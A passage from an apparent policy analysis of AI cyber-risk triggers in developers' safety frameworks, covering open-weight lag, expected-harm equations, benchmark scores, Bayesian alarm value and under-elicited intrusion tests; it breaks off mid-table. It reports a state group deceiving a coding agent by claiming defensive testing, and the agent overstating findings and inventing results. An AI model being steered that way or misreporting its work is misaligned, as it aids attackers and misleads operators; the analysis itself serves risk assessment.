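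If better tools double the length of task that a released model can do, the formula subtracts one doubling time from the lead time, so the company that had 9.4 months is left with 4.7. The damage is limited for a hosted model, because the developer can keep testing it with the newest tools and restrict it if the results change. But a trigger that the developer checks only once, before launch, won't catch the change.

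### Other developers' open-weight models

No company can block another company's release. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. If an open-weight model reaches the harmful level, attackers will have the capability even if every closed developer has obeyed its own trigger.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. To estimate the lag, the institute pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it matches and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February 2026 on tests of single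 skills, but on the cyber ranges it got only about as far as one from November 2025. The institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single-skill tasks.

Estimates of the lag that cover more than cyber are a little longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Signal and Syntax, a site that summarises AI research, reports that CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind across several domains.

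The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, CAISI (2026) and UK AISI tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, with the weights to be released later. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of 10 attempts, about three months after UK AISI had reported the first completion by any model. But it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also failed to run its own code on the target using any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the leading models succeeded with 20 on average. The lag is therefore about three months for a trigger that fires on a single completed range, and longer, by an amount not yet known, for one that requires reliable completion or a working browser exploit.

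Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Attackers can also afford to repeat failed attempts. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, versus roughly $85 with the older closed models in its comparison.

The lag gives defenders a kind of lead time on top of whatever the trigger provides. AISI calls it preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a closed developer's trigger were set at a quarter of the harmful length and the doubling time were 4.7 months, defenders would have 9.4 months plus the lag of 4 to 7 months, or roughly 13 to 16 months in total. With an end-to-end trigger at the harmful length, they would have only the lag.

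Both figures depend on the developer telling defenders when its trigger fires, and on defenders being able to use the closed models in the meantime. The June withdrawal shows that defenders might lose access, since it cut off businesses and government users in allied countries along with everyone else.

It is uncertain how long the present window will last. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports the institute's view that open-weight models may reach cyber abilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 release gives a similar date, between January and April 2027. But the institute had warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight developers would reproduce the large jumps of 2026.

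An open-weight developer can use a trigger to block a model's release, but after publication it can't withdraw the copies, monitor their use or add a filter when somebody builds a better scaffold. So before release it would have to judge the model by what people might get it to do with later tools. If it expected those tools to double the length of task the model could do, it would have to hold back any model that could already do tasks more than half as long as those it considered harmful.

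## How harm can come before full autonomy

A lead-time calculation needs a harmful level, H. A developer might naturally set H at the point where a model can carry out the harmful attack by itself, which may be too high because an attacker working with a much weaker model may be able to do the same damage.

Risk analysts estimate the harm to expect from one kind of attack in a year as

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

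Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this equation to compare the companies' cyber triggers in a common unit. An intrusion needs every phase to succeed, so the chance of success is a product too:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Here p₁ is the chance of getting through the first phase, p₂ is the chance of getting through the second once the first has succeeded, and so on. Because each chance assumes success in the earlier phases, their product is exact even if an attacker who does well in one phase tends to do well in the next.

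Suppose a criminal group attempts a five-phase attack 100 times a year, and its chances of completing each phase are, using invented numbers, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It succeeds in 6.7% of its attempts. Its weakest phase is the third, writing a working exploit. Then it gets a model that raises its chance in that phase to 0.8 and leaves the other chances the same. Later it uses the labour it has saved to attack twice as often.

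| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without the model | 100 | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| Model helps with exploits | 100 | 17.9% | 17.9 |
| Group also attacks twice as often | 200 | 17.9% | 35.8 |
| Model alone, unable to do the fourth phase | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The group now has 5.3 times as many successful attacks as before. If the model can't do the fourth phase, moving from the first machine to the database, its own completion rate is zero however good its exploits are, so an end-to-end trigger would never fire.

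Perfecting a phase whose chance of success is p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, which is 1.25 for the phases at 0.8 and 3.3 for the exploit phase. Help therefore matters most in the attacker's weakest phase, the bottleneck. That could be lateral movement rather than exploit writing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives lateral movement as an example of a phase where an attacker without a model might have very little chance. A trigger based on exploits would miss a model that removed that weakness.

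The same multiplication limits the objection. If the group had a 1% chance at the fourth phase instead of 50%, help with exploits would raise its success rate from 0.13% to 0.36%, the same ratio as before, but it would still fail more than 99 times in 100. Help with a phase also matters less when the attacker has another way through it. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting in by exploit and an independent 40% chance by phishing has a 58% chance of getting in somehow. Raising the exploit chance to 80% increases that to 88%, or by about half, whereas the group in the table nearly tripled its success rate. Even when the model fixes a bottleneck, someone must still be able to do the phases it can't.

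### People who fill the gaps

People carried out some phases of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Chinese state-sponsored group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The group then delegated an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to the agent, which scouted targets, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. The group used it against roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

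Human operators stepped in at "a few decision points". They also had to check the agent's output, because it overstated its findings and invented some results. "A few" and "some" are vague, but the account still shows that people and the model carried out real intrusions together while the model had a weakness that could have stopped it from working alone.

The 80–90% figure measures labour, not contribution to success. An agent might act on invented passwords so often that it gets through one phase only 10% of the time. If a quick human check raises that to 90%, the person has done very little of the work but made success in that phase nine times as likely. The operation would still not meet a trigger that requires the model to act "without human intervention".

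The campaign is much weaker evidence about uplift. A state-backed team might have broken into some of the same organisations without a model, and there is no comparison group to show how many. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that what was new was how the group coordinated them and the volume of work. That is more consistent with the model increasing the number of attempts than with it raising the chance that each attempt would succeed.

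Attackers without a skilled team can buy some of what they lack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models an "initial access broker", a criminal who steals login details and sells them to others. It also describes ransomware operators who supply affiliates with malware, and often servers, for about 20% of each ransom. A criminal who buys access to the manufacturer's network needs an AI model only for the later phases of the attack.

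These markets also reduce how much harm the model adds. If a working exploit is already for sale, a model that writes one saves the criminal the purchase price. Harm rises only to the extent that the price, or the trouble of finding a seller, was stopping people from attacking.

### More attempts and weaker targets

A model can increase the number of attacks without improving anyone's skill, because failed attempts cost little. UK AISI estimated that a run on a cyber range with older closed models cost about $85. If a real attack cost the same and worked only 6.7% of the time, each success would cost about $1,270, far less than most ransoms.

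Ten independent attempts, each with a 6.7% chance of success, would give a 50% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts on the same company wouldn't be independent, though, because security staff who notice the first may block the rest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Cheap attempts are therefore more useful to a criminal who spreads them over many companies than to a spy who needs one particular network.

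Attackers who don't need a particular target can also choose the easiest ones. Jackson and colleagues report that in the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, the AI agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff log in from outside. Choosing targets this way can also raise the chance of success in later phases. If the group in the table picked only companies with no internal monitoring, and this raised its chance of completing the fourth phase from 0.5 to 0.8, its overall success rate would rise from 17.9% to 28.7% with the same model.

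Woodward and Rogoyski say that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. Attacks on such weak targets don't count towards Meta's Cyber 1 or the whole-operation clause of OpenAI's High, so an attacker could be succeeding against poorly secured companies for some time before either trigger fired.

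### What experts expect single skills to add

Murray and colleagues built nine cyberattack scenarios, from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapons designs. They estimated the annual harm in each scenario without AI, then how it would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model with a given test score. The two tests they used measure component skills. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The results are therefore estimates of the harm associated with component skills, whether or not the model can complete an attack alone.

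The scenario they worked out most fully is ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. They assume 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4% is a product of phases:

- 60% for breaking in through a public web application
- 50% for running malicious code
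- 70% for gaining wider permissions
- 65% for spreading through the network
- 80% for doing the final damage
- 85% or 90% for each of four easier phases

The lowest of these is 50%, so a model that made any one phase certain to succeed could at most double the number of successful attacks. That is a smaller increase than in the invented example, where the hardest phase succeeded 30% of the time. Making the two hardest phases certain would multiply the number by 3.3. For small companies with ordinary defences, a large increase in harm would have to come from help with several phases at once, more attackers, or more damage per attack.

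To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert read a description of a benchmark task, imagined a model that could do that task and all easier ones, and estimated the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success in each phase and the damage. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten quantities and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates. The researchers drew many thousands of random samples from the resulting ranges to get a distribution for the total harm.

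This took so much effort that the nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

With the models of October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single term of the equation explained the increases across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. This is some evidence against the idea that attempts that take little time or money will multiply attacks on their own, although new attackers can still add to the total.

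The paper's summary lists initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the final damage) as the phases that gain most from AI. Its detailed analysis adds lateral movement and privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions). The pattern varied between scenarios, and in some, AI lowered the estimated chance of initial access. If uplift is spread this widely, a trigger based on exploit writing would catch only part of it.

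In simulated estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, the most likely number of criminal groups rises from 10 to about 12 with the models of 2025, and to about 18 with a model that can do every task in both benchmarks. The most likely chance of initial access rises from 60% to 66% with the 2025 models and to 77% with the stronger model. The ranges are very wide, with the number of groups running from 5 to 64 for the stronger model.

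The paper also looked for signs that AI lets the same attackers move on to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this in ransomware, where more groups attacked small companies but the number attacking large ones barely changed. For power companies and similar infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more at large targets, but the number of successful attacks did not.

These results are all opinions, mostly a language model's. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities for each phase were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the overall increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts estimated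 that AI would reduce harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to an expectation that the tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' narrow, symmetrical ranges, which pulled down the average. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

They also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. This assumption would overstate the harm from a well-protected model, but it is reasonable for setting a trigger, because the trigger determines whether the developer adds those safeguards.

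### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

Anterola and colleagues go further by estimating the total harm in dollars. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service.

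The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI. The model adds 20%, or 16 million attempts. Of these added attempts, 12% succeed, compared with 10% without AI, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of that, or $49.65 billion, comes from the two least skilled tiers, which cover phishing, common malware, business email fraud and ransomware against small companies.

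On the same assumptions, a model that never completes UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, a simulated intrusion, would still add about $49.9 billion in harm, nearly three-quarters of the total. But Anterola and colleagues set the figures for low-skill attacks by judgement and didn't connect them to results on the range, so those figures are the same whether a model completes six attempts in ten or none. The large share of harm before full autonomy is therefore an assumption of the estimate, and isn't strong support for the objection.

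They openly say that their inputs are their own unverified starting assumptions, and that they chose the ten baseline rows so that the total would come to $500 billion. They call the dominance of low-skill attacks a modelling choice. Some rows look odd on their own. For example, the baseline implies slightly more than one national-scale attack a year, each costing $10 billion, the estimated cost of NotPetya in 2017.

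For attacks on large companies, the calculation instead underestimates the risk, because it leaves out the cooperation between people and models that the objection is about. It treats the model's completion rate on the range as the chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds. A model that never completes the range is therefore counted as adding no risk, even if it gives an experienced gang the one exploit it was missing.

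The completion rate may also far overstate real success. For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues use 60%. When they multiply phase estimates from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, they get 8.4% for what should be the same quantity. They describe this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would cut the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

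The paper also estimates how much safeguards would help once a trigger had fired. Estimated harm falls to $39.3 billion if the public service filters requests, and to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. Harm doubles to $135.8 billion if the developer publishes the weights. The multipliers behind these figures are also uncited priors. The calculation supports at most a conditional claim that if a model adds even 10 or 20% to the number of ordinary cybercrimes, the total annual harm is very large, because ordinary cybercrime already causes so much. The common minimum trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

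### Defence and the size of the damage

Neither paper models what defenders would do with the same AI. Defenders have an advantage because an attack needs every phase to succeed, so blocking one stops it. If the victims in the first example improved their monitoring enough to cut the chance of success in the fourth phase from 0.5 to 0.2, the group's overall success rate would fall from 17.9% to 7.2%, close to what it was before the model was available.

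Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defence prevented 25% of the added harm from low-skill attacks, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion. Preventing 50% would leave $43.1 billion, and preventing 75% would leave $30.7 billion. They think the larger offsets are plausible because defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malware, though this is their own judgement. Preventing all the added harm from low-skill attacks would leave about $18.25 billion, but nearly all of that depends on the doubtful 60%.

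Murray and colleagues left defence out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly worry that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, defensive gains could come too late to protect the first victims.

The reply about scale is harder to answer. In the dollar calculation, a successful low-skill attack costs between $10,000 and $550,000. Millions of such attacks can add up to tens of billions of dollars without any one incident approaching California's $1 billion threshold, let alone the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. More attempts and weaker victims raise the first two terms of the equation but not the third, and picking small companies probably lowers it.

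Only two of the ten kinds of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale, cost more than $1 billion per success. Multiplying the paper's inputs for these two gives about $10 million a year in added harm, or roughly one extra successful attack every 380 years. A developer could still decide that tens of billions of dollars in smaller thefts justify strict safeguards. But those safeguards would address a different harm from the one most frameworks describe, and these inputs give little reason to move a trigger for severe attacks any earlier.

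That low figure depends heavily on which attackers the calculation includes. For the top tiers, Anterola and colleagues estimate the success rate of newcomers whom AI draws into attacks beyond their ability, and they assume most of these fail. They don't count experienced state teams that already succeed some of the time and now have better exploits.

In a scenario from Murray and colleagues, such a team breaks into a large American power company through an unknown flaw in remote-access software, reaches the systems that control the grid, and cuts off power to about a million customers, causing billions of dollars in direct losses. In the simulated experts' estimates, the models of 2025 gave this team no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to do every benchmark task probably would. The team can already do the other phases, so the chance of a severe attack would rise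 while the model was still unable to run one by itself.

In this case, an end-to-end trigger would fire too late for the harm that matters most under the frameworks. The evidence for this case is a language model's judgement, which one human expert checked for implausible numbers. Murray and colleagues add that their method handles rare catastrophes poorly, because it estimates average damage and a few extreme attacks may account for much of that average. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but they doubt that anyone could run a realistic one with the most capable state attackers.

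## What alarms on single skills can and cannot show

A developer that wants an alarm before full autonomy could set its trigger on separate skills. Supporters of end-to-end triggers reply that such an alarm would fire constantly and reveal little. Test scores from 2024 and 2025 confirm that it would fire constantly, but the claim that it would reveal little is only half right because, as Karnofsky argued, an easy test can be reassuring as long as models still fail it.

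### How fast the scores rose

The clearest case is Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark that Murray and colleagues used. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% in late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025. A trigger set anywhere between 25% and 80% would therefore have gone from not firing to firing within about a year. In the next stage, which the Frontier Model Forum calls saturation, models score so high that a benchmark can no longer detect real improvement.

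The Cybench figures come from different developers' own reports, and some cover only a subset of the tasks. The tasks are also public, so a model may have seen solutions in training. Irregular therefore keeps a private set called Atomic Tasks, each of which tests one skill. The hard ones require a model to chain several flaws together, work out an undocumented network protocol or break unfamiliar cryptography. The best available models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 but about 60% by late autumn.

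Irregular kept the tasks fixed but changed both the models and the software around them, so better tools account for part of the gain. That matters less for a trigger than for research on models, since attackers can use better tools too. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, where an AI agent from XBOW reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

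OpenAI saw a similar jump on its own capture-the-flag tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company expected the trend to continue and said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High level. This was sensible, since the alarm was about to fire for every new model, but it meant that the score no longer determined when OpenAI started preparing. Google's early cyber alerts have also fired repeatedly.

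The danger probably didn't grow as fast as the capture-the-flag scores. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin attributes the change mainly to models being able to work for longer, so they can keep trying until something works. He adds that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". Matin is describing his own company's models, and many victims of real campaigns had no such defences. Still, a capture-the-flag score doesn't distinguish a model that gets in quietly from one that makes many noisy attempts.

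Irregular found a further gap between skills and whole intrusions. Models from late 2025 usually wrote correct commands and suggested reasonable next steps. But over thousands of actions, they lost track of the network and of what they had already tried, and they often failed to try another route when one was blocked. Irregular warned against assuming that these weaknesses would last.

### Two warning lines from Shanghai

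Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a rare example of skill scores with published alarm levels. The laboratory proposed two such levels in July 2025. Solving more than 40% of Cybench would trigger a warning about a model helping human attackers, and scoring more than 50% on PACEbench, the laboratory's own set of simulated attacks, would trigger one about autonomous attacks. After either warning, the developer should add safeguards before release.

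None of the 18 models tested crossed either line. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on Cybench, 25%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest on PACEbench, 41.7%. Four months later, the top Cybench score Irregular reported was twice the laboratory's warning level.

The two Cybench results aren't directly comparable. The laboratory ran each task once and stopped the model after 30 messages, so longer runs might well have scored higher. The laboratory said it couldn't rule out that some models had already crossed the lines, and it recommended stronger safeguards for models that came close.

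PACEbench comes closer to measuring end-to-end autonomy, but its warning threshold doesn't require a model to show it. Attacks on single known flaws supplied 30% of the score, getting past firewalls 30%, networks with several machines 20%, and a full attack chain, which no model finished, 20%. A model that completed all the single-flaw and firewall tasks would score 60%, enough to set off the warning about autonomous attacks without finishing the chain.

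In February 2026, the laboratory published an updated report under the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It expanded PACEbench from 15 scenarios to 32 and changed the scoring weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total score, 33.5%. That is lower than the best score of 2025, but the new test is harder.

More useful are the separate scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 59% on single flaws and 37% in networks of several machines, where it often had to tell vulnerable machines from harmless ones. On attack chains it got 13%, which must include credit for partial progress, since no model completed one. Liu and colleagues conclude that success against an isolated target is a poor predictor of success in a realistic network. (Their text also says that no model got past any of the three firewalls, although their table credits three models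 with one each.)

Of the ten models, the three that exploited fewer than 30% of the single flaws made no progress on the chains. The four that exploited more than 40% all made some progress, but none finished. So a low score on single flaws predicted failure on the chains quite well, but a high score did not mean a model could finish one. Ten models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if exploiting a flaw is necessary for an intrusion and far from sufficient.

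These results were also soon out of date. Within a few months, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of UK AISI's range "The Last Ones". A developer that had adopted the 40% threshold on Cybench, and tested as generously as others did, would have had an alarm by November 2025 at the latest, some months before any model completed that range. That warning would have been useful, but the developer could have learned very little from the same alarm about the models that followed.

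### What an alarm does to the probability of danger

Bayes' theorem shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, in the sense that they would make a severe attack substantially more likely. A skill test fires on 95% of the dangerous models and on 60% of the rest. These figures are invented. After an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous is

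(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.077, or 7.7%.

Suppose also that an end-to-end test fires on 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the rest. It misses the other dangerous models because they can help human attackers but cannot finish an attack alone. The table shows the results of both tests on 2,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Result | Dangerous models | Other models | Probability of danger |
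|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Skill test fires | 95 | 1,140 | 7.7% |
| Skill test is silent | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |
| End-to-end test fires | 60 | 38 | 61% |
| End-to-end test is silent | 40 | 1,862 | 2.1% |

On these figures, skill tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A skill alarm hardly raises the probability that a model is dangerous, because most harmless models set it off too. If there is no alarm, that probability falls to less than a seventh of what it was. An alarm from the end-to-end test is much stronger evidence of danger, but the absence of one is less reassuring, because that test misses 40 dangerous models and the skill tests miss only five.

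Alarms on single skills can therefore serve as a quick screen. Building and running a cyber range takes months, and the skill test would let testers skip it for 765 of the 2,000 models, or 38%, but it would miss five dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a similar use, the relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is probably no riskier.

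A test that doesn't fire is less reassuring if testers elicited the model's skill poorly. If they used weak tools or stopped too soon, the test might fire on only 60% of dangerous models and 20% of the rest. The absence of an alarm would then lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 2.6%, not to 0.7%. Failing an exploit test also would not show that a model was safe, because a model that can't write exploits might still be very good at deceiving employees.

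An alarm stops helping once every model passes the benchmark, because it leaves the probability at 5% and never rules a model out. Comparing a model with an earlier one also fails if both score close to 100%. Testers can switch to a harder benchmark, but that may not help for long. Irregular's hard tasks worked for a while after its easier ones were no longer much of an obstacle, but scores on the hard tasks rose from near zero to about 60% in roughly half a year.

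The illustration also keeps the share of dangerous models fixed at 5%, which is unrealistic because the share should rise as models improve. A developer has to estimate the share from evidence other than a string of skill alarms, because the test would fire on most models whether the share was 5% or 30%.

### What a weak alarm can justify

An alarm with a 92% chance of being false sounds useless, but whether to act on it depends on what the action costs. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a measure would avert if it is, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when p × H is greater than C, or

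p > C / H.

Suppose the burden of closer monitoring equals 3% of the harm it would avert, and the burden of restricting a model to vetted customers equals 20%. After a skill alarm, p is 7.7%, which justifies the monitoring but not the restriction. After an end-to-end alarm, p is 61%, which justifies both measures.

The monitoring was already worthwhile at 5%, before anyone ran a test. A skill alarm changes the decision only for measures whose cost ratio lies between 5% and 7.7%, while the absence of an alarm changes it for those between 0.7% and 5%. So this skill test is mostly useful for showing a developer which precautions it can leave out.

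How much a developer can justify spending on a safeguard after a skill alarm depends on the size of the attack it might prevent. Suppose a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of enabling a $200 billion attack, and a safeguard would halve that chance. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard would avert $10 billion of expected harm. Allowing for the chance that a model that sets off the alarm isn't dangerous, the developer could justify spending up to about $770 million. For a $1 billion attack, California's threshold, the limit would be only about $3.8 million. People who agree about what a skill score means may therefore still disagree about how to respond if they have different attacks in mind.

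False alarms can also hurt defenders. OpenAI says that no system can completely prevent misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". In the illustration, the skill test fires on 12 harmless models for every dangerous one. If each alarm led to strict filters, defenders would lose some of the help that 1,140 harmless models could have given them. Flaws would go unpatched for longer, and attackers using other models could exploit them, so a false alarm can cause some of the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

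Safeguards burden defenders in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum says that filters have great difficulty recognising malicious intent in security work, because a request's meaning depends on who is asking and what the target is. User monitoring can flag harmless research. Vetting lets approved defenders keep their access, but smaller organisations may lack the staff or money to meet strict requirements, and these may be the same organisations that can't afford a security team. Attackers can also get past vetting by forging credentials or misusing a legitimate job.

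In December 2025, OpenAI said it would introduce tiered access, with stronger capabilities for qualifying people who work on defence. It was still deciding which capabilities to offer widely. If tiers work, they reduce C, so a weaker alarm can justify them. Other measures barely affect defenders. Protecting a model's weights from theft or monitoring the developer's own use of it can cost the company a lot, but a hospital's security staff can still use the model to check their software. A skill alarm is therefore a better reason for these measures than for filters that apply to every customer.

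Neither OpenAI nor the Forum estimates how much legitimate security work such safeguards prevent. Without that estimate, the ratio omits one of the safeguards' main downsides, and both sides can assume whatever figure suits them.

### Tying the alarm to the attacker's hardest phase

Supporters of skill triggers can answer much of this by proposing a better choice of skills. The skill test in the illustration does badly because it fires on 60% of harmless models. A trigger that covered only the skills attackers most lack could lower that rate, because it would not fire on models that can only do what attackers can already do.

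Suppose a test of this kind fires on 85% of dangerous models and 15% of the rest. An alarm would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 23%, and silence would lower it to 0.9%. Silence would be almost as reassuring as it is from the original skill test, and an alarm would be three times as informative. These figures are also invented, and we don't know whether anyone can build such a test.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a method called bottleneck assessment, which tests whether a model has capabilities that experts believe would remove bottlenecks to severe harm. For cyber, it lists five:

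- planning an attack
- discovering an unknown flaw and exploiting it
- developing complex malware
- gaining wider permissions and moving through a network
- carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target

The model has to do these significantly better than other available resources. Reproducing an exploit that anyone can download therefore doesn't count as removing a bottleneck, however well the model does it.

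Choosing the skills requires working out where attackers struggle. Rodriguez and colleagues selected 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert reviewed each case or estimated it separately. The researchers then converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

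| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponisation, which includes preparing the attack code, is the largest cost, which gives some support to triggers based on building exploits. Reconnaissance is second, but few triggers mention it. In the large data breaches, the costs were more evenly spread, so no single skill would have made as much difference.

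The shares describe a competent team that can already do every phase. If a model made weaponisation free, such a team could carry out 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many attacks on the same budget. For a criminal who can't write attack code at all, the same help might raise the number of attacks from none to several. A novice's bottlenecks may be quite different from a median Google specialist's, so a trigger meant to cover novices would need its own survey.

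The effort a step takes is also an imperfect guide to where attacks fail. An attacker has to get through every phase, so a step that takes an afternoon but usually alerts the defenders can limit attacks more than one that takes a month and nearly always works. The survey could easily miss such steps because it covered only attacks that succeeded or came close to doing great damage, which leaves out attempts that ended at the first alarm.

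A single case can change an average considerably. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context. Ten people from one company could also share the same blind spots.

Even if the experts choose the right skills, tests may not exist for them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting flaws and often overlook evading detection and keeping access. In their results, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes evading detection, but only 6% of those in exploiting flaws. A developer that tested only exploitation would have missed the model's strongest skill, though the percentages are rough because the 50 challenges were divided among several skills.

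The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to consider the five capabilities together, but says it remains unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. If help with any one of them were enough, the alarm would probably fire almost as often as before. If all five were necessary, it would fire only after a complete attack on a hardened target, so the bottleneck trigger would become an end-to-end trigger.

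Bottlenecks also change as models improve. If working exploits become easy for everyone to get, attackers will be limited by something else, perhaps how long they can stay in a network before security staff notice. A trigger still tied to exploits would keep firing for a skill that no longer limited attackers, and would miss the first model that made it easy to stay hidden. Developers would have to repeat the survey often enough to notice the change, but the one Rodriguez and colleagues ran estimated the cost of attacks without AI.

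## How tests of complete intrusions can read low

An end-to-end trigger depends on whether the model finishes the intrusion, so testers don't have to choose which skills to measure. But a model that can finish an intrusion may still fail in the test if testers make too few attempts, stop each attempt too soon or give the model poor tools. The trigger then fires late even if its threshold was well chosen.

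The best-documented case is "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that Folkerts and colleagues at UK AISI described in a 2026 paper. According to CAISI, the simulated company has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. The agent has to scout the network, move from machine to machine and take full control, along a route the designers planted.

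A run's budget of 100 million tokens is far more text than a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a set-up in which software replaces the older part of a long run with a summary that the model writes. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal for partial progress.

### Completions by model

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported the first completions. The table combines those results with later ones.

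| Model | Attempts at 100M tokens | Average steps (of 32) | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None; 10 attempts at 10M | 1.7 | 0 |
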